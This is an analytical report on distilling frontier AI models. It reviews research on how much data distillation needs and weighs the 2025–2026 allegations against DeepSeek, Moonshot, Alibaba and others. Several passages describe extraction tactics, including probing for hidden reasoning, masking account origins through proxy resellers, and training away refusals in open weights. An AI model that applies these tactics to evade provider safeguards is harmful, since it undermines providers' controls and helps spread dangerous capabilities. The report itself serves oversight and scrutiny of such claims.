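On SWE-bench alone, the set of 18,000 does nearly as well as the set of 100,000. The larger set does better on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, and in the average. The set of 264,000 does worse than the set of 100,000 on both tests, so size predicts performance poorly when the data differ in kind. Raoof and colleagues also compared 95 sources of tasks, using 10,000 trajectories from each and a smaller student. The student solved from 0% to 32% of a sample of SWE-bench problems, depending on the source. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) found in a controlled comparison that a large set of artificial coding tasks taught a student slightly less than a much smaller set of real ones. Training on the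 paper's own collection of real tasks raised a 30-billion-parameter student's score on SWE-bench Verified from 22.0% to 64.0%.

These counts understate the traffic, because an agent calls the model at every step and the provider processes each call as a separate exchange. If each trajectory has 30 steps, 100,000 trajectories amount to 3 million exchanges, and even 500 amount to 15,000, not counting the failed attempts that the developer discards. Raoof and colleagues found that trajectories with more steps made better training data, which raises the number further. A developer seeking agentic skills is therefore much more likely to leave a conspicuous record than one seeking mathematical reasoning.

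### Drawing out an ability and adding one

Most of these results can be explained if fine-tuning does two things. It can get a model to use what it has already learned, which may take only a few hundred or a few thousand good examples, and it can teach the model something new, which takes more examples. LIMO's failure on the older Qwen model, the 7B student's need for a lot of data and the steady gains in chemistry all fit this explanation. So does the failure of broad imitation in 2023, when Gudibande and colleagues argued that a fine-tuning set a thousand times smaller than the pretraining data could not make up for what LLaMA had never learned.

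*On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) tests skills and knowledge separately in an artificial setting. The researchers taught a student model a set of invented facts and how to look them up one after another. They gave teacher models more facts, and in some cases a branching way of combining them, then distilled with 20,000 prompts. The student learned the skill but not the new facts. This may be partly because in on-policy distillation the student writes the answers and the teacher corrects them, and a student will rarely write a fact it has never seen. Fine-tuning on the teacher's own text exposes the student to whatever facts that text contains.

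A scaling law for distillation would ideally give the number of exchanges needed for a given gain. *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) offers a law of another kind. For a student of fixed size, the share of questions that it still gets wrong at its best is nearly proportional to the share that the teacher gets wrong, with a cap on how much a stronger teacher counts:

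$$1 - s \approx k\,(1 - t)$$

where $s$ and $t$ are the student's and teacher's scores and $k$ depends on the student. If the teacher improves from 60% to 80%, the student's errors halve as well. Among teachers with equal scores, the smaller one taught better. The law covers models from one family and a method in which the teacher responds to the student's attempts, so it says little about how many answers a developer would have to buy from a rival.

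The student's size sets another limit. In *AgentArk* (2026), which distils the discussions of several cooperating models into one, a student with 0.6 billion parameters stopped improving when the number of teachers rose above five, and sometimes got worse. A student with 8 billion parameters kept improving, but by less with each increase. On a narrow enough task, though, even a tiny student needs few examples. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to summarise and classify articles from 401 examples. On a check of the summaries' content, the student scored 76.2 when taught by a reasoning model and 57.0 when taught by an ordinary model of the same size.

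All of the 2025 reasoning results depended on visible traces. Closed providers have since hidden theirs, but Chang, Elsahar and colleagues point out in *Watermark Basins* (2026) that this does not prevent distillation.

### Anthropic's findings

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports from the company's own research that distillation can bring "significant uplift" in agentic work, coding, data analysis and logical reasoning with fewer exchanges than the detected campaigns used. It also reports that a model distilled from a frontier model can help someone achieve dangerous capabilities in biology or cyber operations, "even when the harvested exchanges contain little about those subjects". Anthropic attributes this to general reasoning, which a student model learns in one field and can apply in another.

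The company does not name the teacher or the student behind these results, and gives no number of exchanges, test, score or comparison with a student trained on other data. "Fewer" is a very loose bound, because the campaign totals in the document range from a little over 400,000 exchanges to over 151 million. A transfer with 300,000 exchanges would fit the statement, and one with 50 million might too. Without a control, a reader also can't tell how much the same student would have gained from an open model's answers instead of Claude's.

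Anthropic has good reasons to withhold the details of an experiment on dangerous capabilities, and it sees more real distillation traffic than any academic group. But it also has a commercial interest in showing that distillation is dangerous. It could publish the number of exchanges and the scores on harmless subjects without helping anyone build a weapon.

The first result is easy to believe because public experiments achieve large gains in mathematics and coding with far fewer than 400,000 examples. The second has some public support. LIMO's training set contained only mathematics, yet the student's score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, rose from 48.0% to 66.7%. The closest public test is *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026), which found that harmless-looking answers from a frontier model could make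 open models more capable at harmful tasks.

Other results show that such spillover is unreliable. When Ye and colleagues trained the same base model on 114,000 OpenThoughts examples, which included some science, its GPQA score fell to 42.9%. *ReAD* (2026) warns that distilling for one capability can have unintended effects on others, sometimes for the worse. A student may also absorb things its training text never mentions. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) found that a teacher's hidden preferences showed up more clearly in the student as the amount of unrelated text grew. But a preference is much simpler to pass on than competence in biology, and the effect grew with more data, so the study gives no reason to expect much spillover from a small dataset.

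### Narrow adaptation for weapons

Someone might want a model that helps with a weapon, not a general competitor to Claude. The 2023 experiment with Natural Questions, the 401 articles and the small coding sets all suggest that such a narrow goal needs few examples. If the reasoning results carry over, those examples might not have to mention weapons. The provider would then see a modest number of ordinary-looking questions, and a high-volume alarm or a dangerous-topic filter would have little to detect.

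There is good evidence that a small set of exchanges can draw out reasoning from a strong base model in mathematics, and reasonably good evidence in coding. The evidence that the gain extends to dangerous subjects is suggestive at best, and comes mainly from one public study and Anthropic's summary. A model can also score higher on multiple-choice science questions and still be unable to guide someone through building a weapon, which takes specific and often practical knowledge. If the base model lacks that knowledge, a few thousand exchanges about something else are unlikely to supply it. A developer could ask for it directly, but the content of the queries would give the provider a reason to refuse or investigate.

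The risk is therefore greatest where an open base model already has most of the relevant knowledge but uses it badly. The student would not inherit all of the provider's protections. Anthropic says its safeguards do not transfer through distillation. Gudibande and colleagues found that their students picked up some of ChatGPT's tendency to avoid toxic text, but a provider's filters run outside the model, and anyone who has a model's weights can train away its refusals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones.

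## The 2025 allegations that DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's models

DeepSeek released R1, the teacher model in several of the published training experiments, in January 2025. Later that month, OpenAI said that DeepSeek might have distilled OpenAI's models. OpenAI has not published its logs and DeepSeek has not published its training data, so outsiders must judge the case from company statements, testimony to Congress, press reports and one peer-reviewed paper.

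### The traffic of autumn 2024

The earliest event in the case became public only after R1's release. On 29 January 2025, Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025) reported that Microsoft's security researchers had seen people taking a large amount of data through OpenAI's API the previous autumn, and believed these people might have links to DeepSeek. Microsoft, then OpenAI's largest investor, told OpenAI about the activity.

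Bloomberg's anonymous sources said the traffic could breach OpenAI's terms of service, or the group could be getting around limits on how much data it could obtain. The article does not give the number of accounts or exchanges, name the OpenAI model involved, or explain what connected the group to DeepSeek. Microsoft declined to comment, and neither DeepSeek nor High-Flyer, the hedge fund where DeepSeek began, immediately replied.

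The dates make the suspicion plausible. Fortune (2025) notes that OpenAI released a preview of its reasoning model o1 in September 2024 and the full version in December, when very few other models could reason through problems step by step. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning trace from users, but Fortune suggests that the step-by-step answers alone could have helped a rival train a reasoning model. A developer working on one that autumn had an obvious motive to collect those answers. It also had an innocent reason to query OpenAI's models, since it would want to compare its own model with them.

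OpenAI's first public statements were more cautious than those of David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, who told Fox News on 28 January that there was "substantial evidence" of distillation but described none. OpenAI responded that it was "reviewing indications" that DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled" its models. But it told the Financial Times that it had seen evidence of distillation, according to Semafor's *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model* (2025). investingLive (2025), summarising the same interview, adds that OpenAI declined to give details, and Data Center Dynamics pointed out that the company had offered no proof.

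### The House committee's report and OpenAI's memo

In April 2025, the US House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) published a report concluding that it was "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation to create its model. The law firm Mintz (2025) writes in its summary of the report that leading American AI companies told the committee they had "high confidence" that DeepSeek had distilled their models.

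In some of that testimony, according to CyberScoop, industry leaders said there was evidence that DeepSeek employees had used aliases and international banking channels to buy "dozens" of accounts for American models. An unnamed OpenAI executive also wrote to the committee that an internal review had found DeepSeek employees circumventing guardrails to extract reasoning outputs. Claims Journal (2025) reports that OpenAI also accused DeepSeek of using OpenAI's models to grade answers and to filter and transform training data. A passage quoted by Calcalist shows that OpenAI's evidence also included observations of R1 itself.

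The evidence in all these accounts is what companies told the committee after examining their own records, and they had a commercial interest in the result. That doesn't make the testimony false, and OpenAI was better placed than anyone to know what had happened on its own API. But readers of the report can't check how OpenAI identified the employees or how much they extracted.

OpenAI sent the same committee a memo, *Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI*, on 12 February 2026. *OpenAI says China's DeepSeek trained its AI by distilling US models* (Seetharaman and Arámburo, 2026) quotes the memo's two central claims about DeepSeek. OpenAI wrote that it had observed accounts "associated with DeepSeek employees" developing ways around its access restrictions, including third-party routers that masked where queries came from. It also wrote that it knew DeepSeek employees had developed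 code to obtain outputs from American models "for distillation in programmatic ways".

Bloomberg reported, in a story on the memo carried by the Taipei Times, that the finding about accounts came from an internal review. It also reported that OpenAI described networks of unauthorised resellers and said distillation had continued and grown more sophisticated despite the company's attempts to crack down. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to either news agency. OpenAI declined to comment further on the memo, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*.

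FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington research institute, says that OpenAI released the memo publicly. The passages that the press quotes don't include the number of accounts or exchanges, or the dates of the activity. Eleven days later, Anthropic gave a number for the exchanges it attributed to DeepSeek.

OpenAI's claim about code may not have come from its usage logs. An API log can show that a program is sending queries, because they arrive too fast and too regularly for a person to have typed them, but the program runs on the customer's machine. OpenAI's records could include parts of the program if DeepSeek's staff asked ChatGPT for help writing it. Otherwise, OpenAI must have had another source. The quoted passages don't show which source OpenAI used.

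### How the claim hardened in the retelling

In early 2025, OpenAI spoke of evidence and indications of distillation, and Microsoft declined to comment. FDD incorrectly says that both companies claimed DeepSeek had partly trained R1 on ChatGPT. John Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, responded to the 2026 memo by saying that Chinese companies had "ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek".

In April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute testified to the same committee. The written testimony, *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026), states as fact that DeepSeek carried out a distillation attack to create R1. Mahmood cites the committee's own 2025 report and says that independent reporting has corroborated it. The two articles cited as corroboration date from 29 January 2025, and their headlines concern OpenAI's investigation and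 Sacks's remark. Most of the apparent corroboration therefore leads back to OpenAI.

Mahmood also estimates that DeepSeek researchers "likely used a few accounts to create a few thousand data samples". This estimate is hard to reconcile with the "dozens" of accounts in the committee's report. Mahmood cites DeepSeek's R1 paper, which describes a set of thousands of examples, but DeepSeek says they came from its own models.

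### DeepSeek's reply

DeepSeek gave its fullest answer in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. In the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the company says it trained V3's base model, on which it built R1, only on ordinary web pages and e-books. It acknowledges that some of those pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", from which the base model may have learned indirectly. But it says it did not intentionally include OpenAI's synthetic data in the cooldown, the last phase of pretraining, and that all the text in that phase came from web crawling.

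The supplement also explains where the fine-tuning examples came from. DeepSeek had first trained R1-Zero, whose reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, by reinforcement learning alone. For R1, the company collected thousands of prompts and had R1-Zero write several solutions to each. It kept the solutions that were correct and readable, and used V3 to tidy them. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a more conversational style. A language model then rewrote more examples in the same style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek doesn't name that model, but it was probably V3 as well.

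A later round of fine-tuning used the 800,000 samples that DeepSeek also used for its small distilled models. About 600,000 were reasoning samples from an intermediate version of R1, with V3 judging some of the answers. The rest covered subjects such as writing and translation, and DeepSeek took some of these from the data it had used to fine-tune V3. Every model the supplement names in this process belongs to DeepSeek.

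When Nature's referees asked about OpenAI's models, DeepSeek's researchers replied that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called the rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, one of the referees, could not be completely sure that DeepSeek had avoided OpenAI's examples. But he thought other laboratories' attempts to replicate R1 showed that its method was probably good enough without them.

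These denials do not address the charge that DeepSeek used OpenAI's models for grading and filtering. DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not copied OpenAI's reasoning, and in the supplement it denied intentionally using OpenAI's text in one phase of pretraining. DeepSeek also names V3 in the supplement as the judge of R1's training data, which implicitly answers the charge for that step, but not for the fine-tuning data that R1 took over from V3. Press accounts can hide this gap because they use "distillation" for different things. Seetharaman and Arámburo explain it as having an older model evaluate a newer one's answers, while Bloomberg explains it as training on another model's outputs.

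The referees could examine DeepSeek's description of its data, but the company did not publish the data. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, part of an index of AI developers' disclosures, gives DeepSeek credit for naming the models that generated its synthetic data. It gives no points for explaining how the company acquires data, partly because DeepSeek has not fully described what went into the steps from V3 to R1. A critical review of the Nature paper, which the reviewer introduces in *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, also objects to opaque disclosure of the training data.

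DeepSeek also reports an experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small open model. It chose this model because it was released in August 2024, a month before o1, so its pretraining data could not have included o1's reasoning. After about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary fine-tuned version. On AIME 2025, the scores were 18.1% and 4.6%.

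This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can improve mathematical reasoning without any examples from o1. It is weaker evidence about R1, which is far larger and scored far higher. The base model's release date rules out o1's outputs in its training data, but not those of earlier OpenAI models, which were already common on the web. The small model may also not be typical, since DeepSeek reports elsewhere in the supplement that reinforcement learning on another model of 7 billion parameters did not meaningfully improve its AIME performance.

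### Four propositions

The accusers and much of the press coverage run together four propositions that need different evidence:

1. DeepSeek staff queried OpenAI's models.
2. They collected the outputs in bulk.
3. DeepSeek used those outputs in training.
4. Those outputs explain R1's performance.

OpenAI's logs can show which accounts sent queries, and OpenAI can try to connect those accounts to people through names, payments and network addresses. There is hardly any dispute that some querying took place, because DeepSeek has published results for OpenAI's models. The supplement reports how GPT-4o performed with 64 attempts at each AIME 2024 question and 16 attempts at each of 366 other competition problems.

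If DeepSeek ran those tests itself, the tests alone produced nearly 7,800 worked answers in mathematics, more than nine times the number of examples that the LIMO team used to train its student model. Comparing a new model with its rivals is normal research, but the logs would resemble those of distillation, with a long run of difficult problems, each sent many times, and step-by-step solutions returned. Showing only that DeepSeek staff were behind such traffic would therefore be weak evidence of distillation.

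Usage logs are best suited to supporting the claim that outputs were collected in bulk, since the provider can count the exchanges and compare the accounts. Microsoft's reported observation, the testimony about dozens of accounts and OpenAI's memo all point to collection beyond ordinary testing. If OpenAI is right that the people involved used aliases and masked routes, that also suggests they expected OpenAI to object, but Chinese customers may have other reasons for disguising their location. Without a count, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether "a large amount of data" means thousands of answers or tens of millions.

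It is reasonable to think that bulk collection probably took place, with OpenAI's word as the main reason for thinking so.

The decisive evidence on whether DeepSeek used the outputs in training is inside the company, in the training files, the programs that assembled them, and what the people who did the work know. The saved text could have gone into R1's fine-tuning set, a comparison with other models, or an experiment that DeepSeek abandoned.

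Grading and filtering are partial exceptions, because the queries contain the student's drafts or the developer's data. If OpenAI's account is correct, its logs may contain some of the material DeepSeek was preparing for training. An investigator could compare this material with DeepSeek's files, or perhaps with text that its released models produce. A match would be much stronger evidence than a large number of mathematics questions, but the investigator would still need to find out whether DeepSeek trained on the material after OpenAI's models had processed it.

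Usage logs can't show the route that DeepSeek admits, in which a crawler collected OpenAI's answers from the web. That route could also explain why V3 often identifies itself as ChatGPT, which Mahmood treats as a sign of how much distillation there was.

**Explaining R1's performance.** Even complete access to DeepSeek's files might not settle this. It calls for a comparison between R1 and the same model trained without OpenAI's outputs, and DeepSeek may never have trained such a model. The closest public substitute is the supplement's comparison of R1 with R1-Zero, which had no fine-tuning examples, on coding problems from a benchmark called LiveCodeBench:

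| Difficulty of the problems | R1-Zero | R1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 98.1% | 100.0% |
| Medium | 58.8% | 83.5% |
| Hard | 17.1% | 34.4% |

If DeepSeek has described R1-Zero accurately, that model's scores come from its base model and reinforcement learning. R1's improvement over R1-Zero then comes from fine-tuning examples, whatever their source, and further reinforcement learning. Answers bought from OpenAI could therefore have helped R1, especially with harder problems, but could not have supplied most of its ability. The successful replications that Tunstall mentions support this conclusion. Text generated by OpenAI's models could still have contributed to both models through the pretraining data.

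DeepSeek's other results show why it might have wanted a teacher model anyway. When it trained a 32-billion-parameter base model with reinforcement learning alone, the model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, well below the 72.6% scored by the student of the same size fine-tuned on R1's answers. DeepSeek concludes that distillation works better for small models and takes less compute.

The accusers also offer two competing explanations for R1. FDD presents distillation as a way around export controls, with DeepSeek relying on American models instead of its own hardware. The House committee also alleges distillation, but it says DeepSeek reportedly used tens of thousands of restricted Nvidia chips as well. Both explanations may be true, but the more chips DeepSeek had, the less distillation is needed to explain what it achieved, and no public account includes an estimate of how much each contributed.

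### What the traffic gave warning of

Microsoft's researchers reportedly noticed the traffic one to four months before DeepSeek released R1. This counts in favour of logs, because someone on the provider's side had a sign of the activity before any outsider could have tested the model. The public learned of it only after the release. According to a later Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times, OpenAI's private warnings and its joint investigation with Microsoft also began shortly after R1 came out.

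The delay may have ordinary causes. Companies seldom announce that they are investigating a customer, connecting accounts with an organisation takes time, and OpenAI may have acted against the accounts privately. R1 probably also changed how OpenAI interpreted the traffic. In autumn 2024, a large collection of answers could have been a breach of terms by any of OpenAI's many customers. By late January, DeepSeek had a model that scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, slightly above o1's 79.2%, and the same records had become possible evidence of how DeepSeek built it. If so, the logs were more useful for reconstructing the transfer afterwards than for detecting it as it happened.

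Bloomberg also reported that the notice came from Microsoft's researchers, not from OpenAI's own monitoring. If that account is complete, OpenAI depended on a partner to learn that its outputs were being taken. A plan that relies on one provider's logs for early warning would have to allow for the possibility that the provider won't detect the extraction itself.

FDD notes that DeepSeek was reportedly preparing a major new model when OpenAI sent Congress its February 2026 memo, so this warning came before the release. Lawmakers learned that DeepSeek was probably still gathering outputs. But the published quotations don't identify which abilities it was trying to copy or estimate how much the outputs would help, so lawmakers had to guess what the new model would be able to do.

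Someone monitoring only chips in 2024 would have had less evidence. DeepSeek's reported pretraining run for V3 was below both the American and the European compute thresholds, and no count of its chips could have shown a connection to OpenAI. In April 2025, the House committee was still relying on reports about how many restricted chips DeepSeek had. DeepSeek later said that it had trained R1 mainly on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until the United States tightened its export controls in 2023.

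## Provider and government disclosures of 2026

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation without publishing how many accounts or exchanges were involved. In 2026, Google and Anthropic published such numbers for campaigns against their own models, and three US security agencies made accusations that covered several providers. The usage logs behind these documents remain unpublished, but the documents are the fullest public account of what a provider can learn from its own records.

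### Five disclosures in seven months

Google published first, on 12 February, the day OpenAI sent its memo to Congress. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts meant to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning traces. Google infers from the breadth of the questions that someone wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. It does not say who ran the campaign, when it took place or how many accounts were used, though it says that private companies and researchers around the world have made such attempts. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) calls the document a self-assessment in which Google is both the victim and the hero.

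A hundred thousand prompts is not far above the scale of academic work. Muennighoff and colleagues sent Gemini about 59,000 questions for their s1 experiment and collected its reasoning traces, so their traffic might have looked rather similar in Google's log.

On 23 February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Its next disclosure was a letter to two US senators, dated 10 June, which Reuters obtained. In it, Anthropic attributed another 28.8 million exchanges to operators affiliated with Alibaba, according to the Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026).

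In their joint advisory of 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six companies of extracting "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, and describe distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy. Two days later, Anthropic published its largest set of figures in a report on misuse of Claude, in which it accuses seven Chinese companies.

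| Disclosure | Accused | Period | Exchanges | Accounts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google Threat Intelligence Group, February | Nobody named | Not given | Over 100,000 | Not given |
| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek | Not given | Over 150,000 | About 24,000 for all three companies |
| | Moonshot | Not given | Over 3.4 million | |
| | MiniMax | Not given | Over 13 million | |
| Anthropic's letter, June | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 |
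| NSA, CISA and FBI, September | Six companies | Since at least late 2024 | "Millions" | Not given |
| Anthropic, September | Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in one of two main pools |
| | Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
| | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given |
| | Zhipu (Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
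| | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |

The September report also accuses SenseTime and MiniMax, but gives no number of exchanges for either.

The disclosures differ in how fully they explain their attributions. In February, Anthropic said it had identified each company with high confidence from network addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, and in some cases from industry partners who had seen the same activity on their own platforms. In September, it again claimed high confidence but described its method only in general terms. It said it uses metadata and irregular activity to find accounts that belong to proxy resellers, then tries to connect the traffic to an organisation. In their entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot, the US agencies list the teacher models and the abilities they say each company took, but do not explain the basis for these claims.

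### Signs of distillation

Anthropic's February post lists three hallmarks of distillation: a huge volume of requests concentrated in a few areas, highly repetitive prompts, and content that is especially valuable for training. Repetition is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a company that builds a product on Claude also sends the same instructions with every request, often from several accounts. Volume is a poor guide too, since successful products also generate many requests.

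The content of the prompts is better evidence. Anthropic says DeepSeek asked Claude to take a completed answer and write out the reasoning that might have led to it, to grade answers against set criteria, and to produce "censorship-safe" alternatives to politically sensitive questions. According to the September report, every request in Alibaba's main campaign contained a fixed instruction to write out the reasoning before the answer. An ordinary customer might want to see some reasoning, but would have much less use for millions of explanations in a uniform format.

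Anthropic also describes a company that sent more than 12,000 requests, each trying a different technique for extracting Claude's hidden reasoning, and then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. Zhipu allegedly sent captured reasoning traces back to Claude to be cleaned. Cleaning hundreds of thousands of a model's reasoning traces has no obvious purpose other than training another model on them.

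MiniMax's reaction to a new Claude model is more ambiguous. When Anthropic released the model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A developer that wanted the best available teacher would do this, but many customers with legitimate products also switch to a better model as soon as they can.

### Signs of identity

The disclosed evidence does not establish who sent the requests. Anthropic says DeepSeek's accounts had synchronised traffic, identical usage patterns and shared payment methods. Those signs link the accounts to one another, but a proxy reseller with many customers may control them. Anthropic found one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated requests. In September, it reported that some accounts Alibaba had used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.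 Attributing every exchange in such a pool to one company would overstate that company's total.

Providers still need to link accounts, because each may look harmless by itself. The ten-day operation attributed to Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, an average of five or six per account per day. A person using a chatbot at work could easily send more. But on Alibaba's busiest day, nearly 3 million exchanges came from a little over 3,500 accounts, or about 850 each, and a provider might notice that volume without linking the accounts.

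False identities are weak evidence of distillation. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so even a programmer there who only wants help with a website has to disguise their location or go through a reseller.

Anthropic relied on other evidence to connect traffic with a company. It says it traced request metadata to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched metadata to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. For MiniMax, it used metadata and infrastructure, then checked the timing against the company's public product roadmap.

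The matches with staff are the most persuasive evidence, but their strength depends on which metadata matched, and Anthropic doesn't specify this. Anyone can copy a name or job title from a public profile when registering a false account. A network address inside the company, or a payment card that a known employee also uses elsewhere, would be much stronger evidence. The roadmap adds little by itself, because a company that releases models every few months will have a launch soon after almost any period of heavy traffic. Observations by other companies are more useful if those companies identified the same organisation independently, but Anthropic doesn't name them or describe what they saw.

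In the September report, Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek silently forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them. If the user in a conversation believes they are talking to Kimi, Moonshot's chatbot, that is strong evidence that the request came from Moonshot. It isn't conclusive, because Anthropic also says that many of the conversations it received came through third-party routing services, and such a service could make the substitution itself. Anthropic describes how DeepSeek chose which customers' requests to forward, which suggests that Anthropic knows more about DeepSeek's system than the forwarded text would reveal, but it doesn't explain how it learned this.

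The evidence about coding may be even more important. According to Anthropic, SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation pipeline and to launch and monitor training runs, and Alibaba used Claude to develop its training infrastructure. The provider's logs could therefore contain parts of the program that turns saved answers into training data. Anthropic also states as fact, without giving its grounds, that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning in Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Code in the logs may be the basis for this claim.

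### What an exchange count includes

Anthropic labels each total in its September report the "scale of distillation attacks", but its descriptions of the campaigns show that the totals cover quite different activities, some of which would produce few training examples.

When Moonshot forwarded a customer's question to Claude, the answer served that customer whether or not Moonshot kept a copy. Anthropic says Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of these exchanges. The 300,000 requests in the ten-day operation are about 1% of the 23 million exchanges Anthropic attributes to Moonshot, but Anthropic describes the operation as one instance and doesn't give a total for forwarded traffic. It doesn't break down DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges either. Xiaomi, by contrast, allegedly replayed its customers' saved conversations to Claude purely to generate training data.

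The number of exchanges can differ greatly from the number of useful answers, as Zhipu's total shows. Anthropic attributed more than 3 million exchanges over ten days in June to Zhipu, and says most of them were for cleaning text that Zhipu had already collected. A reasoning trace that goes through Claude once to be produced and again to be cleaned adds two exchanges to the log but at most one example to the training set.

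Some of MiniMax's 13 million exchanges may have been ordinary programming rather than distillation. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that MiniMax also used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, for its internal software development. Anthropic describes the targets of MiniMax's campaign as agentic coding and tool use, and a company's own programmers use Claude for the same things. If MiniMax had 300 programmers whose coding agents each called Claude 1,000 times a day, they would generate 13 million exchanges in about six weeks without any distillation. Anthropic says that the volume, structure and focus of the prompts were distinct from normal use, which makes it unlikely that internal coding explains the whole campaign. But Anthropic has not published how much ordinary coding it found or whether it excluded that coding from the count.

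Other errors lower the published totals. A provider can count only the traffic it detects, and Anthropic says that some companies bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude instead of sending the queries themselves. Anthropic's figures also exclude the same companies' use of GPT or Gemini. It is reasonable to treat the published numbers as minimums for suspicious traffic, but not for the number of examples used in training.

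The disclosed figures do not give a reliable trend. DeepSeek's total rose from 150,000 exchanges in February to 12.1 million in September, about 80 times as many. But the February figure has no stated period, the September figure covers only 14 days, and by then the total included forwarded customer requests. Anthropic also strengthened its detectors between the two disclosures. DeepSeek's use of Claude probably did grow, but some of the increase could come from better detection or broader counting.

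Adding up the disclosures creates further errors because the June letter and the September report both count Alibaba's traffic from 1 May to 5 June. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), by the Washington research institute SCSP, avoids this double counting by adding only the February and June figures. It reports a total of at least 44.8 million exchanges and notes that the individual figures sum to 45.35 million. It also states that the figures are the provider's allegations, that they cover different periods, and that nobody has independently verified them.

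### Teachers newer than their students

The most obvious problem with the US agencies' advisory is its dates. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Most of the twelve models came out after that, beginning with Claude 3.7 in February 2025, so they can't have contributed to the original version of either DeepSeek model.

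DeepSeek kept updating both models, however, and the agencies may have meant the whole series:

| Teacher on the agencies' list | Teacher's release | Next DeepSeek release in the R1 or V3 series |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3-0324, March 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | R1-0528, 28 May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | Early August 2025 | V3.1, late August 2025 |
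| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2-Exp, the same day; V3.2, December 2025 |

With the later versions, the order of events is possible, although some of the intervals are very short. The period the agencies give still doesn't fit the release dates. Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 came out between August and the end of September 2025, so nobody could have collected their outputs through a public API by the middle of that year. Either the collection went on for longer than the agencies say or some of the models on the list are wrong.

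The entry on MiniMax has a similar fault. The agencies say that the company used Gemini 3 Pro, among other models, to improve M2. MiniMax released M2 in October 2025 and Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November, so the claim can be true only of later versions such as M2.1. The list of Moonshot's teacher models includes GPT-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download for free and run without an account, so its presence there is weak evidence that Moonshot extracted restricted capabilities.

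These errors suggest that the agencies combined material from different periods without checking it closely, though they don't show that the companies are innocent. Because of the errors, and because providers may have supplied much of the material, it is unwise to treat the advisory as independent confirmation of the providers' claims.

### Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5

Timing is also central to the accusation that Moonshot used outputs from Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's strongest widely available model, to build its Kimi K3 model. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made the accusation on 22 July, about a week after K3's release. *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's outputs were used to build K3, and that researchers disagreed about whether the dates made this possible.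 Kratsios also accused Moonshot of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips abroad.

Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically that because Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, Moonshot must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes the post, along with AI experts who called the accusations "political" and "reckless".

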